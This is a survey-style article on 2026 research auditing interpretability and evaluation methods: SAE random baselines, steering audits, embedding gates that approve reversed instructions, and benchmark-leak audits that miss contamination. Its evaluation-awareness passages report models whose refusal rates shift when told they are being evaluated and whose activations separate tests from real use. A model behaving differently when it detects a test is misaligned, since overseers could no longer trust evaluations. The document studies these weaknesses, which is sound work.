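Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Their first abstract stated that SAEs recovered only 9% of these features while explaining 71% of the variance. The later conference abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* limits the claim to three of the four SAE types tested, which recovered 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered features much better. On real activations, however, frozen TopK SAEs came as close to their trained counterpart as frozen SAEs of the other types did to theirs.

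An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without learning the true features. Suppose the true features are A and B, but the SAE learns only the directions A + B, A − B and B − A. It can still reproduce A perfectly as half of A + B plus half of A − B, and B as half of A + B plus half of B − A.

A high cosine similarity with a true feature shows that a learned feature has roughly the right direction, but not that it activates when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used toy models to test features that counted as recovered because their cosine similarity with a true feature was at least 0.90. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of these features never became active when the true feature was present, compared with 9% in a well-trained SAE.

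Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In their abstract they go further and conclude that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The random baselines support only the narrower claim. If a trained and a random SAE get the same score, the score is not evidence that the trained features are real, but they may still be real. The synthetic test is more direct evidence against the features, but it uses data in which every feature occurs independently of the others, unlike in language.

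### An audit of the benchmark suite

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and compared scores with true quality on synthetic data.

Repeating an evaluation of one SAE with different random seeds showed that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on single-feature sparse probing for the difference to be meaningful. The headline gap between trained and random SAEs on this measure is about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which makes their comparison more precise than one between single runs, but the gap is still close to the noise.

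Two measures failed badly. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. The evaluator switches off the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. As a positive control, Chanin built a perfect SAE for the synthetic data, using the true feature directions and coefficients. At the standard setting, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the evaluator switched off 500 features instead of 10, the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

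Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one category, such as one profession, damages the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. Its correlation with true quality was −0.03 at the standard setting, but +0.42 for features that the SAEs were too small to contain, which Chanin had included as a negative control. When the evaluator switched off 500 features, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

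Sparse probing did better. With 16 features, its correlation with true quality ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task. But its scores bunched together at the top on simple tasks, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable measure was a version with 113 datasets instead of 5, and even this had trouble separating variants of the same type of SAE.

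Chanin could not check the interpretability or causal editing measures against known features, because both need real language. Of the three measures in the headline comparison, only sparse probing has passed such a test.

### Tasks on which trained features win

Stronger evidence for SAE features comes from tasks on which random features clearly fail. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to find the same item in two systems, such as a theorem written for two proof checkers. Its baseline replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of features and almost the same number active at a time.

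Before running the comparison, they wrote down what each outcome would mean. If the trained features significantly outperformed the random features on at least 12 of 16 tasks, the paper would keep its title. If the random features were within noise of the trained ones on at least 8, they would credit the method's success to its weighting scheme instead. The trained features won 16 of 17 comparisons. In matching theorems from Lean to HOL Light, the trained features scored 0.90 and the random features 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always came first.

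The weighting scheme, which reduces the influence of features that are active on many items, mattered just as much. Without it, the scores on that task were 0.49 for trained features and 0.48 for random ones, and on three language-matching tasks the random features did better. Trained SAEs seem to contain useful rare features that common ones normally obscure. A benchmark that weights all features equally could easily fail to show the difference between trained and random features.

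Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features from different SAEs have similar effects in image models. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random seeds, matched each feature with the closest one in another SAE, and removed the two separately. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting, but none passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions.

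The 0% is less informative than it looks, because the random SAEs were almost certain to fail whatever the trained ones had learned. Li shows that the mismatch between two features, measured at the layer where they are removed, is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ measures how well their activity agrees, and r is their relative strength. With the best possible r, the mismatch is 1 − (cρ)², so it cannot fall to the limit of 0.25 unless c is at least 0.87. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, even the closest of several thousand random directions will have a cosine far below that.

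The 12% to 70% figure itself is the better evidence, because features that have the same effect in independently trained SAEs are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. They could still reflect patterns in the images more than how the model works.

### Steering, and what to compare it with

A baseline can also be too hard to beat, as happened in an audit of activation steering. To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations while it runs, as Xun did in the small transformer. A common method starts with pairs of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. Researchers take the difference in activations between the two examples in each pair, average these differences across pairs, multiply the result by some strength and add it to the model's activations.

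If the behaviour changes, the direction may have captured the intended concept, but any sufficiently large disturbance might have had a similar effect. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) describes a preregistered audit designed to separate these explanations. Its main test used 128 pairs to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users who are wrong. The effect, measured as the change in the model's relative preference between two answers, averaged 4.23 points.

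They compared this direction with 960 others, 320 from each of three families. A model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, so they scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, instead of scaling them all to the same length.

| Comparison family | How Luo and colleagues built each direction | Larger effect than the real direction | Adjusted p | Cosine of 0.5 or more with it |
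|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | At random from all possible directions | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main subspace | At random from the eight main dimensions of variation in the activations | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | From the same pairs, with each difference reversed at random | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

To pass, the real direction had to beat all three families of random directions at the 1% level, both in its average effect and in a stricter test on the questions where steering worked worst. The average effect passed against the first two families but failed against the sign-randomized one. Four of the 320 sign-randomized directions had a larger average effect, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016. If only two had, the p-value would have been 0.009, and the average effect would have passed against all three families.

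### The ledger of failed runs

Luo and colleagues kept every failed and aborted run in a published ledger. Their first screen used 100 directions per family. After correction for three families, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, about 0.03, so no effect could have been significant at the 1% level.

They then required a simulated power of at least 0.90, meaning that the test would detect a real effect at least 90% of the time. With 199 directions per family, the power was 0.887, and the rule stopped the run. With 299, it was 0.947. The final test would also have needed more than 199 directions, because with 199 its smallest possible p-value would have been 3/200, or 0.015. The 0.887 must therefore refer to an easier criterion. The final audit used 320 directions, which is just enough for the final test.

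The first version of the software to run on a GPU also failed in a small trial. The repaired version identified all six patterns the researchers had planted. A separate detection rule found only 6 of 18 planted effects, so the researchers wrote a second version of the rule. It found all 18 and raised no false alarms on 6 cases without an effect, but these were the same 24 cases that had revealed the first version's failure, so the perfect score is not an independent test.

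A preregistered precursor study predicted the signs of two effects, and both came out reversed. The researchers recorded it as a failed study and did not merge it with later data. Elsewhere, they withdrew a claim about the causal path through which steering works. The results for the model Qwen2.5 that the plan had named as reference points did not reproduce on independent data, even though the wider experiment had collected 59,292 measurements.

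### Near-copies of the direction under test

The sign-randomized family looked like the most demanding of the three comparisons. It uses the same pairs and the same calculation as the real direction, but randomly reverses some of the differences, which is supposed to destroy the only thing that matters, their consistent link to the concept.

To see what can go wrong, take the extreme case in which all 128 differences are identical. If 70 keep their sign and 58 are reversed, the average is 12/128 of the original difference. It still points in the same direction, so scaling it up to the standard strength produces an exact copy of the direction under test. If 58 keep their sign and 70 are reversed, the result is the exact opposite of that direction.

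Real differences agree only partly, so the copies are imperfect. Let u be the real direction at length 1 and dᵢ the difference for pair i. With n pairs, the reversed differences add up along u to a typical size of √n times the root mean square of dᵢ·u. The length of their whole sum is typically √n times the root mean square of the lengths of the dᵢ. The number of pairs cancels, and the cosines with the real direction have a standard deviation of roughly

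A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(length of dᵢ)

In this experiment A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. Collecting more pairs would not have helped, because the formula does not depend on n. Pairs that agree better about the concept make A larger, so the baseline becomes harder to beat as the steering direction becomes cleaner.

All four sign-randomized directions that outperformed the real one were close to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Within this family, the correlation between a direction's cosine and its effect was 0.94. Across all three families, even directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the full effect.

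Luo and colleagues found this after the audit, by rebuilding all 960 directions from the recorded random seed. They then calculated the same spread for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and it was at least 0.44 in every one. All 21 come from two related series of Qwen models, so the problem may be smaller in other models.

### What the failed comparison means

The p-value of 0.016 is still valid for testing the narrow hypothesis that the labels in the pairs meant nothing. Under that hypothesis, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive example, so the real direction would be one more random draw and would rarely rank near the top. The audit could not reject this hypothesis at the 1% level. But many of the random directions were near-copies of the real one, so the failure to reject is poor evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the concept.

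A positive control supports the same conclusion. The researchers planted directions with a known cosine to the direction that changes the behaviour fastest. Their test, which required a planted direction to beat all three families, detected a cosine of 0.20 but missed one of 0.15. The real steering direction had a cosine of 0.154, so the audit was likely to miss an effect of that size, especially since it used a stricter threshold than the 5% used in the planted test.

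The isotropic family has the opposite weakness. Nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the real one, so beating them shows only that the real direction matters. Many directions only loosely related to it would beat them too. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines of the comparison directions, which requires no extra model runs.

They left the original verdict unchanged, which was right, because dropping a comparison after it has failed would be selective reanalysis. Dropping it would not have changed the verdict anyway, because the result failed the stricter test against all three families. That test used the seventh-worst of the 128 questions, where steering had moved the model 1.5 points in the wrong direction. However, nobody had measured the test's power.

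In later experiments, some directions did pass the audit, including one that makes a model continue an English text in French. These experiments used a balanced version of the sign-randomized family, in which exactly half the signs in each block of 16 are reversed. If all pairs agreed equally well, their shared part would cancel completely, so this version should produce fewer near-copies, although the paper does not measure them. But the real direction reverses no signs, so it could never occur as a draw from the balanced version, which undermines the usual justification for the p-value. None of the passing results held up under a check that allowed for a slight departure from even odds in the signs.

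A simpler comparison revealed more about what the steering did. Luo and colleagues gave two models 64 facts, each in one version where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. Two models and two scoring methods gave four sets of results. In all four, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which a paper on sycophancy would normally report as success. In three, it also lowered the score when the user was right, by more than the plan allowed, so in those cases steering may simply have made the model more inclined to contradict the user.

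## Results withdrawn after an adversarial review, and the rules that followed

In August and September 2026, three researchers published studies that also described results they had withdrawn after adversarial review. Scott Frias replaced a faulty comparison with a matched one, and Theodoros Moutesidis wrote a preregistration to address the faults of a pilot. Jiabin Zheng withdrew seven findings and based rules for every later analysis on the causes.

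### Reversed instructions that looked like copies

AI agents often have to check whether two texts mean the same thing, for example after one program rewrites another's instructions. A common method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. If the similarity is above a fixed threshold, the software accepts the rewrite.

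*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined such thresholds. One test instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" left the similarity at 0.96, far above the 0.60 the software required.

Frias at first made a stronger claim, that embeddings hardly change when a sentence's meaning is reversed. Frias ran 20 sentences, each with a reversal and a faithful restatement, through nine embedding setups. In all 180 cases, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. The 180 cases are not independent, because the same 20 sentences recur nine times and the nine setups use only seven models.

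AI agents then reviewed the claim adversarially, under scoring rules that Frias had committed before seeing any result. They found that the reversed and restated instructions differed in how much of the original wording they kept, as well as in meaning. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. In the drug example, the sentences share 10 of 12 distinct words, an overlap of 0.83. The average was 0.715 for reversals and 0.062 for restatements, so an embedding that registered only wording would also have produced 180 out of 180.

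A fair comparison needs four variants of each original. The invented examples below use the original "Close the valve before you start the pump".

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Shut the valve before you start the pump | Seal off the line first, then switch on |
| Opposite meaning | Open the valve before you start the pump | Leave the line unsealed when switching on |

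The withdrawn claim compared the bottom left cell with the top right. The matched design compares cells within one column, where the overlap is about the same. Frias's corpus has 80 such pairs, built from 10 originals for each of two tasks. Frias balanced the overlap without running any of the embedding models, so that they could not influence the choice of texts. An earlier, handwritten corpus had failed the overlap check because groups that were supposed to match had overlaps of 0.721 and 0.520.

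With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. This refutes the original explanation but is weak evidence for the opposite one, because all 36 comparisons use the same 80 pairs.

The practical warning still holds, because real rewrites resemble the unmatched comparison. The deployed software that Frias audited rejected nothing, accepting all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning and all 15 faithful rewrites. But embeddings can carry the missing information, since the two best setups separated reversals from paraphrases at matched overlap with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90.

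Frias also preregistered two repairs. Switching to a better embedding model failed, as predicted. Frias had expected adjusting the threshold for word overlap to work, but it scored 0.750 on one corpus and 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 0.5.

Frias had built the matched corpus to expose this confound, but then drew a headline claim from two cells that were not matched. A second claim, derived from the first, was also withdrawn. Frias concludes that "vigilance did not protect us, but the de-confounded design did." The design was not enough on its own, though, because the corpus already contained the right comparison and Frias used it only after a review prompted the change. The reviewers tried to refute only the headline claims and did not test, for example, the finding that none of four software test suites included a reversed instruction.

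### A pilot that became a preregistration

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) studies an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent proposes findings, a second model called the verifier checks each one against the recorded evidence, and ordinary code applies the verdict before the report goes out. Moutesidis wanted to know what this verification stage contributes.

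The pilot had 15 runs on a deliberately insecure training application, three with the full system and three with each of four controls removed in turn. Every run of the full system had higher precision (the share of reported findings that are real) than every run without the verifier stage. The first write-up called this comparison "clean".

Moutesidis then told an AI reviewer to try to refute the result. The reviewer calculated how often chance would produce such a separation. If two arms have three runs each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs rank highest, and in 2 of them every run in one arm outranks every run in the other. Five arms form ten pairs, so chance would produce one complete separation on average, the same number the pilot found.

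The scores were also unreliable. They came from a keyword rule tuned to the titles of findings from the same 15 runs, and the rule counted any unmatched title as false. In 7 runs, it rejected a finding that the system had treated as real, according to its log.

A blinded rescoring, in which a model judged the findings without knowing which arm each came from, had a different fault. The software gave the judge only a summary of each finding, so the judge rejected findings whose proof was stored elsewhere. When Moutesidis fixed this, the full system's score went from the worst in the pilot to the best, while the verdicts for the arm without the verifier did not change. The verifier's apparent benefit therefore depended on what evidence the software gave the judge.

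The preregistration for the next experiment answered these faults one by one.

| Fault in the pilot | Clause in the preregistration |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule tuned to the pilot's own findings | The main measure counts findings rejected before the report, which needs no judge. A fresh model session scores precision under a frozen guide, with the arm hidden |
| Judge saw only part of the evidence | The judge receives evidence from everywhere the run stored it |
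| Later runs inherited state from earlier ones | Each run starts with a fresh application and no memory, in a random order fixed beforehand |
| Four controls under study at once | Only the verifier stage differs between the arms |
| Three runs per arm and no planned test | Ten runs per arm, with exact tests and a 5% significance level |
| One prompt called the run "a controlled arm" | No prompt mentions an experiment, and the arms' prompts differ by one configuration sentence |

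In the registered experiment, the median number of rejected findings was 2 per run with the stage and 0 without it (p = 0.00003). This difference was almost guaranteed, because switching off the stage that rejects findings reduces rejections whether or not those rejections are correct. Median precision, a more informative measure, was 47.1% with the stage and 35.3% without it (p = 0.0087), although the two arms overlapped. The judge came from the same model family as the agent, and the planned human check was still pending at publication. The share of known flaws that the agent found did not differ significantly, at 25% with the stage and 20% without it.

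Moutesidis logged six deviations from the plan. One added a safety instruction to both prompts after 11 of the 20 runs. The stage increased rejections both before and after this change.

The clause about varying only one thing solved only part of the problem, because the stage combined the verifier with the code that applied its verdicts. In another preregistered experiment, Moutesidis switched the two on and off separately in 40 runs on two training applications. The verifier rejected 29 findings and the code's own acceptance rules rejected none, although earlier drafts had given the code part of the credit.

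This experiment also measured how many real findings the stage discards. With both parts on, the system kept 76 of the 81 findings that the judge considered real, or 93.8%. The plan required 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90%, but the lower bound was 87.5%, so the system failed this criterion.

### Telling a model that it is in an experiment

The pilot prompt that mentioned "a controlled arm" contained what psychologists call a demand characteristic, a cue to what the experimenter expects. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) showed how much people will do for an experimenter. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour tended to reply "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In an earlier study by Orne, an effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis.

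Orne thought that researchers could study these cues but never eliminate them. He also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because subjects who notice them try too hard to be honest. The cues may affect people less than he believed. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which stating the hypothesis did not change the results.

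Testing language models poses an additional problem because their training data describe many famous experiments and the expected results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group of actors gives an obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but followed it in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials with either prompt.

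The name may have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this by giving a task the name of the wrong experiment. The name also mattered only for some effects. No prompt made gpt-oss-120B show the common human bias of continuing a failing project because of money already spent.

The same notice can also affect models in opposite directions. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, told six models that they were in an evaluation that safety researchers would review. On alignment-related prompts, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose by 5.4 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 6.7, while the other four models showed no detectable change. Researchers therefore can't correct for such a notice by subtracting a standard amount. In Moutesidis's pilot, only one arm received the notice, so the notice's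 effect couldn't be separated from that of the missing control. Moutesidis discarded that arm's result.

Leaving out the word "experiment" may not be enough to keep a model from recognizing a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, an AI judge found no sign that the model was aware of being tested.

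But benchmark questions also look different from ordinary messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated format from context with a two-by-two design like Frias's, and found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues compared their probes with random directions, but that comparison cannot rule out this explanation, so it is unclear whether the models recognise tests or only their format.

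Moutesidis's registered experiment still has a weakness of this kind. The agent could infer from the configuration sentence that the verifier was off, then propose findings more cautiously. Moutesidis saw no sign of this but could not rule it out.

### Seven withdrawn findings about peer review

Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asked whether reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still reward complicated vocabulary now that language models can produce it easily. Zheng compared 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 with 81,850 reviews that one model family wrote with a single prompt in early 2025. Because the model's standard was fixed, a change across submission years in what its reviews favor should reflect changes in the papers. A change found only in the human reviews suggests that the reviewers' preferences changed.

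Seven findings did not survive adversarial retesting.

| First claim | What broke it |
|---|---|
| Numbers in the abstract help a paper | The search pattern also matched model names such as GPT-4o. Numbers that report results had no detectable effect |
| Reviewers penalise promotional words | 71.8% of the word list was standard vocabulary |
| Reviewers penalise words typical of AI writing | 75.4% of the list was ordinary vocabulary, and the distinctive words had no effect |
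| Complex vocabulary became a disadvantage | With controls added, the effect was close to zero |
| Reviewers' overall preferences reversed | The correlation of −0.335 came from a single year, with an interval from −0.746 to +0.301 |
| Reviewers increasingly reward varied sentence length | They do reward it, but the increase was indistinguishable from zero |
| Complex vocabulary affects presentation and soundness scores differently | The number of authors explained the effect on presentation |

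The first claim had a p-value of 5 × 10^-7. Like Otterson's truncation artifact, the result was not due to chance, because the pattern had a real association with the names of AI models.

Zheng drew three standing rules from these failures:

- **Print the matches.** Before using a word list or search pattern, print its twenty most frequent matches in context. This would probably have exposed the first three errors within minutes.
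- **Resample small samples.** Before interpreting a set of coefficients from a small sample, run a bootstrap to see how much they vary. This addresses the supposed reversal of preferences.
- **Control for obvious structural factors.** Do this before interpreting a result. This addresses the seventh claim, where the omitted factor was team size.

A general requirement, rather than any of the three rules, covers the sentence-length claim. Every claim must pass a correction for multiple testing and have a 90% confidence interval that excludes zero. Of 23 tests specified in advance, 12 passed.

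The seventh withdrawal may have gone too far. Before Zheng controlled for the number of authors, the coefficients for complex vocabulary were +0.0192 on presentation and −0.0247 on soundness, a gap of 0.044. Afterwards they were −0.0036 and −0.0416, a gap of 0.038. The positive effect on presentation disappeared, but most of the gap remained, and it is about 3.5 standard errors even if the two estimates are treated as independent. A control can remove one effect without removing the difference between two, so an auditor should test the difference directly.

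Because of the faulty word lists, Zheng also changed the main measure. It now separates technical terms from other long words, because a combined list mostly measures a paper's topic. For the other long words, the standardised coefficient on human scores fell from +0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, while the coefficient on the model's scores stayed almost level, at +0.080 and +0.082.

As a null baseline, Zheng ran 40 random word lists through the same analysis. Their average trend was −0.0005, and none was as steep as the real list's trend of −0.0097. The paper gives an empirical p-value of 0.000, but with 40 random lists the smallest defensible value is 1/41, or about 0.024. The human coefficient for technical terms also fell almost as fast as the one for other long words. Reviewers may therefore have discounted long words in general, not just those that language models made easy to produce.

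### Redesigns and standing rules compared

Frias's matched corpus tests the word-overlap confound more directly than any general rule could, but it took 80 specially written pairs and addresses only that confound. Zheng's rule about printing matches takes almost no effort and applies to any word list, including one with a fault nobody suspects yet.

A rule about "obvious" factors still depends on someone noticing them. Word overlap was obvious to Frias, who still overlooked it in a headline claim. Rules that software enforces avoid this problem. One of Zheng's regressions contained redundant variables, so its coefficients had no unique solution. The software returned standard errors of 0.0000 instead of an error message, which made the results look highly significant. Zheng's robustness code now checks for redundant variables before it reports anything.

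Zheng also uses a program that checks whether every number in the manuscript appears in the results file, but it does not check what the number refers to. Zheng had to recalculate everything after discovering that the public abstracts included revisions made after submission. In the paper, −0.0433 is both the change in the human coefficient for other long words on the revised abstracts and the change for technical terms on the submitted ones. This may be a coincidence, but the program would accept the number in either place even if one were a copying error.

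According to its correction log, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, kept two claims in its abstract after withdrawing them from the main text. A replacement title then attributed the loss of the main result to a positive control, when the actual cause was a statistical correction for clustered data. A useful rule would be to search the title, abstract and conclusion for every withdrawn claim.

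Moutesidis kept the fresh starts and frozen tests for the 40-run experiment, but also kept the configuration sentence that tells the agent whether the verifier is on. Frias recommends two standing rules for other developers. They should add to their test suites pairs that share wording but differ in meaning, and evaluate any repair on texts that someone else wrote.

Organisations must also ensure that someone carries out the changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes assigning a deadline and a responsible executive to each finding that requires a remedy, and restricting the audited work until someone has verified the remedy.

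Checking that a rule is in place does not show that it works. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, adding one sentence to an AI auditor's rulebook raised the share of flaws it found, but a rule about grading the findings brought no demonstrated improvement. Zheng does not report whether the three rules have prevented any later errors. One way to find out would be to give analysts faulty word lists, show only some of them the twenty most frequent matches, and count how many in each group notice the fault.

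## Benchmark audits that missed the fault they were built to find

Researchers can test an audit by planting the fault it is meant to detect. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) built an audit for leaked test questions and then deliberately leaked some questions to a model. In one experiment the leak raised the model's score by 49 percentage points, but the audit did not detect it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined the software they were using to audit five safety benchmarks. They found faults that had already produced believable numbers, including one they had introduced while repairing another.

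### Leaked questions and the gap they should produce

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, and its score no longer measures ability.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models trained on general text but not as assistants) by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. Some wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 2.7% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. That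 penalty is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have memorised questions that it never recites.

CleanScore needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer, so outsiders can use it on models they do not control. A language model wrote two new versions of each public question, with the same numbers, facts and answer. The advantage of the public wording for one question is

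D = score on the original − average score on the two new versions

A model that answers the original and one of the two new versions correctly has D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The audit averages D over all sampled questions. A model that can solve the problem should do about equally well on all three versions. A model that has memorised the published wording should do better on the original, so a leak should produce a positive average.

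Rewording can also make a question slightly harder, which produces a gap without any leak. To estimate this effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 private maths problems and 40 private science questions, each in three versions. No model could have seen these, so a leak cannot explain any gap on them. They report a leak only if the confidence interval for the public gap excludes zero both before and after they subtract the private gap and allow for a 2-point mismatch between the two sets.

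None of the five open models met this rule on 200 questions from either benchmark. The largest gap was 4.5 points, with a margin of error of 5.8 points. In the first run, a 320-token limit cut off as many as 40.7% of one model's GSM8K replies, the same problem that spoiled Otterson's experiment. With a 768-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 71% to 93%, but its gap stayed close to zero.

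These null results are weak evidence. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits in which the public wording gave a model a 10-point advantage. The full rule detected it in only 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, largely because the private sets were small. The interval for the public gap detected it in at least 96%, but a harder rewording can produce the same result as a leak. A more sensitive test raised false alarms in up to 69% of simulated audits. The simulations assumed that an advantage from a leak applies only to the original wording.

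### Most of a planted leak carries over to new wording

To check that assumption, Opoku and Banahene trained models on leaked questions. Each model's 1,000 training records included the original wording of 100 of the 200 audited GSM8K questions. The other 100 served as a comparison, because further training can change a model's general ability.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the leaked wording rose from 46% to 61%, while accuracy on the unleaked questions fell from 49% to 40%. The effect of the leak is the difference between these changes, 15 − (−9) = 24 points. The same calculation gives 8.5 − (−9) = 17.5 points on new versions of the leaked questions, which the model had never seen. Only the remaining 6.5 points could contribute to the gap that CleanScore measures.

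Three other models, and three more training runs for each of the four, gave similar results. On average, a leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on new wording. The audit therefore misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the leak raised accuracy more on the new wording (21 points) than on the leaked wording (18 points), so it moved the gap in the wrong direction. All four models have only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the leaks were concentrated, so the share missed could be quite different in a large model whose training data contained the questions once among trillions of words.

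CleanScore had passed an earlier positive control, in which Opoku and Banahene leaked questions to two even smaller models before auditing any real one. In one model, the gap grew by 2 points and the interval excluded zero. In the other, which was the model they had originally registered, the gap grew more, but the estimate was too uncertain to count. These results met their condition for going ahead. But the control checked only whether a leak widened the gap, not how the change compared with the model's gain from the leak. An instrument can pass such a control while missing most of the effect.

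### A leak of 49 points and a gap of −2

The ARC audit scores the model differently, without having it write an answer. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. The new versions reword the question but keep all four options word for word.

Opoku and Banahene realised that a model could memorise the options, so for the positive control they added a "deep paraphrase", which rewords the options as well as the question. They then leaked 100 ARC questions to StableLM-2-1.6B. Accuracy on the leaked wording fell from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on the other questions rose from 40% to 44%. The effect, which is the difference between these two changes, was −22 points. The experiment failed because their plan required an effect of at least +5 points before they could interpret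 anything else.

The training records had the wrong format for this scorer. Each record ended with a line such as "Answer: A", but the scorer never shows the model a list of options or prompts it for a letter. Training had taught the model to favour whichever option was listed first, probably because that option came straight after the question in the training text. The model chose the first option for 68% of the leaked questions. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, had fallen from 1.01 to 0.16, so training seemed to have gone well, and only the threshold in the plan exposed the failure.

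The next study differed only in its records, each of which contained the question followed by the text of the correct option. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions. The last column subtracts the change on unleaked questions.

| Version of the leaked questions | Before training | After training | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 100% | +49 points |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 42% | 98% | +51 points |
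| Question and options reworded | 38% | 60% | +24 points |

The leak changed the gap by 49 − 51 = −2 points, with an interval from −11 to +7. An outside auditor with only the finished model would compare 100% with 98% on these questions and find a gap of +2 points. Neither figure gives reason to suspect a leak. The model had memorised the text of the correct options, which was the same in both versions.

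The result in the last row needed another study. At first, only 25 of the 100 unleaked questions had a deep paraphrase. Opoku and Banahene planned to substitute the change on ordinary rewordings if a check on 20 questions showed that it was within 5 points of the change on deep paraphrases. The two differed by 10 points, so the researchers reported the deep-paraphrase result as only descriptive. They then wrote the 75 missing versions and repeated the training, leaving out questions whose options nobody could reword, such as balanced chemical equations. The effect was 24 points, with an interval from 9 to 39. Three more training runs brought the average down to 20. The same training without a leak produced no effect larger than 2 points on any version, so the leak was responsible.

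Rewording the options would therefore have exposed about half of this leak (49 − 24 = 25 points). The other half would have stayed hidden because the model had learned something about the answers that did not depend on their wording. However, no human has checked the deep paraphrases, and a careless rewording could turn a wrong option into a right one.

### Why the failed study stayed in the paper

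The plan for the failed study ruled out further ARC studies, whatever the result. Opoku and Banahene ran another anyway, explaining that the fault was in the format of the leak, which anyone can confirm by reading the training and scoring programs without running them. They report the failed study in full, and they tell readers who reject this reasoning to treat the failed study as the result and discount the later study.

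The usual danger of rerunning an experiment until it succeeds is smaller here, because the repair was meant to make the model learn the leaked questions, while the finding is about whether the audit can detect what the model learned. Opoku and Banahene had also decided how to interpret every outcome before the new run. If they had published only the successful study, readers could not have judged any of this or learned how hard it is to plant a fault properly. Three earlier attempts had failed to make a model learn the leaked questions at all.

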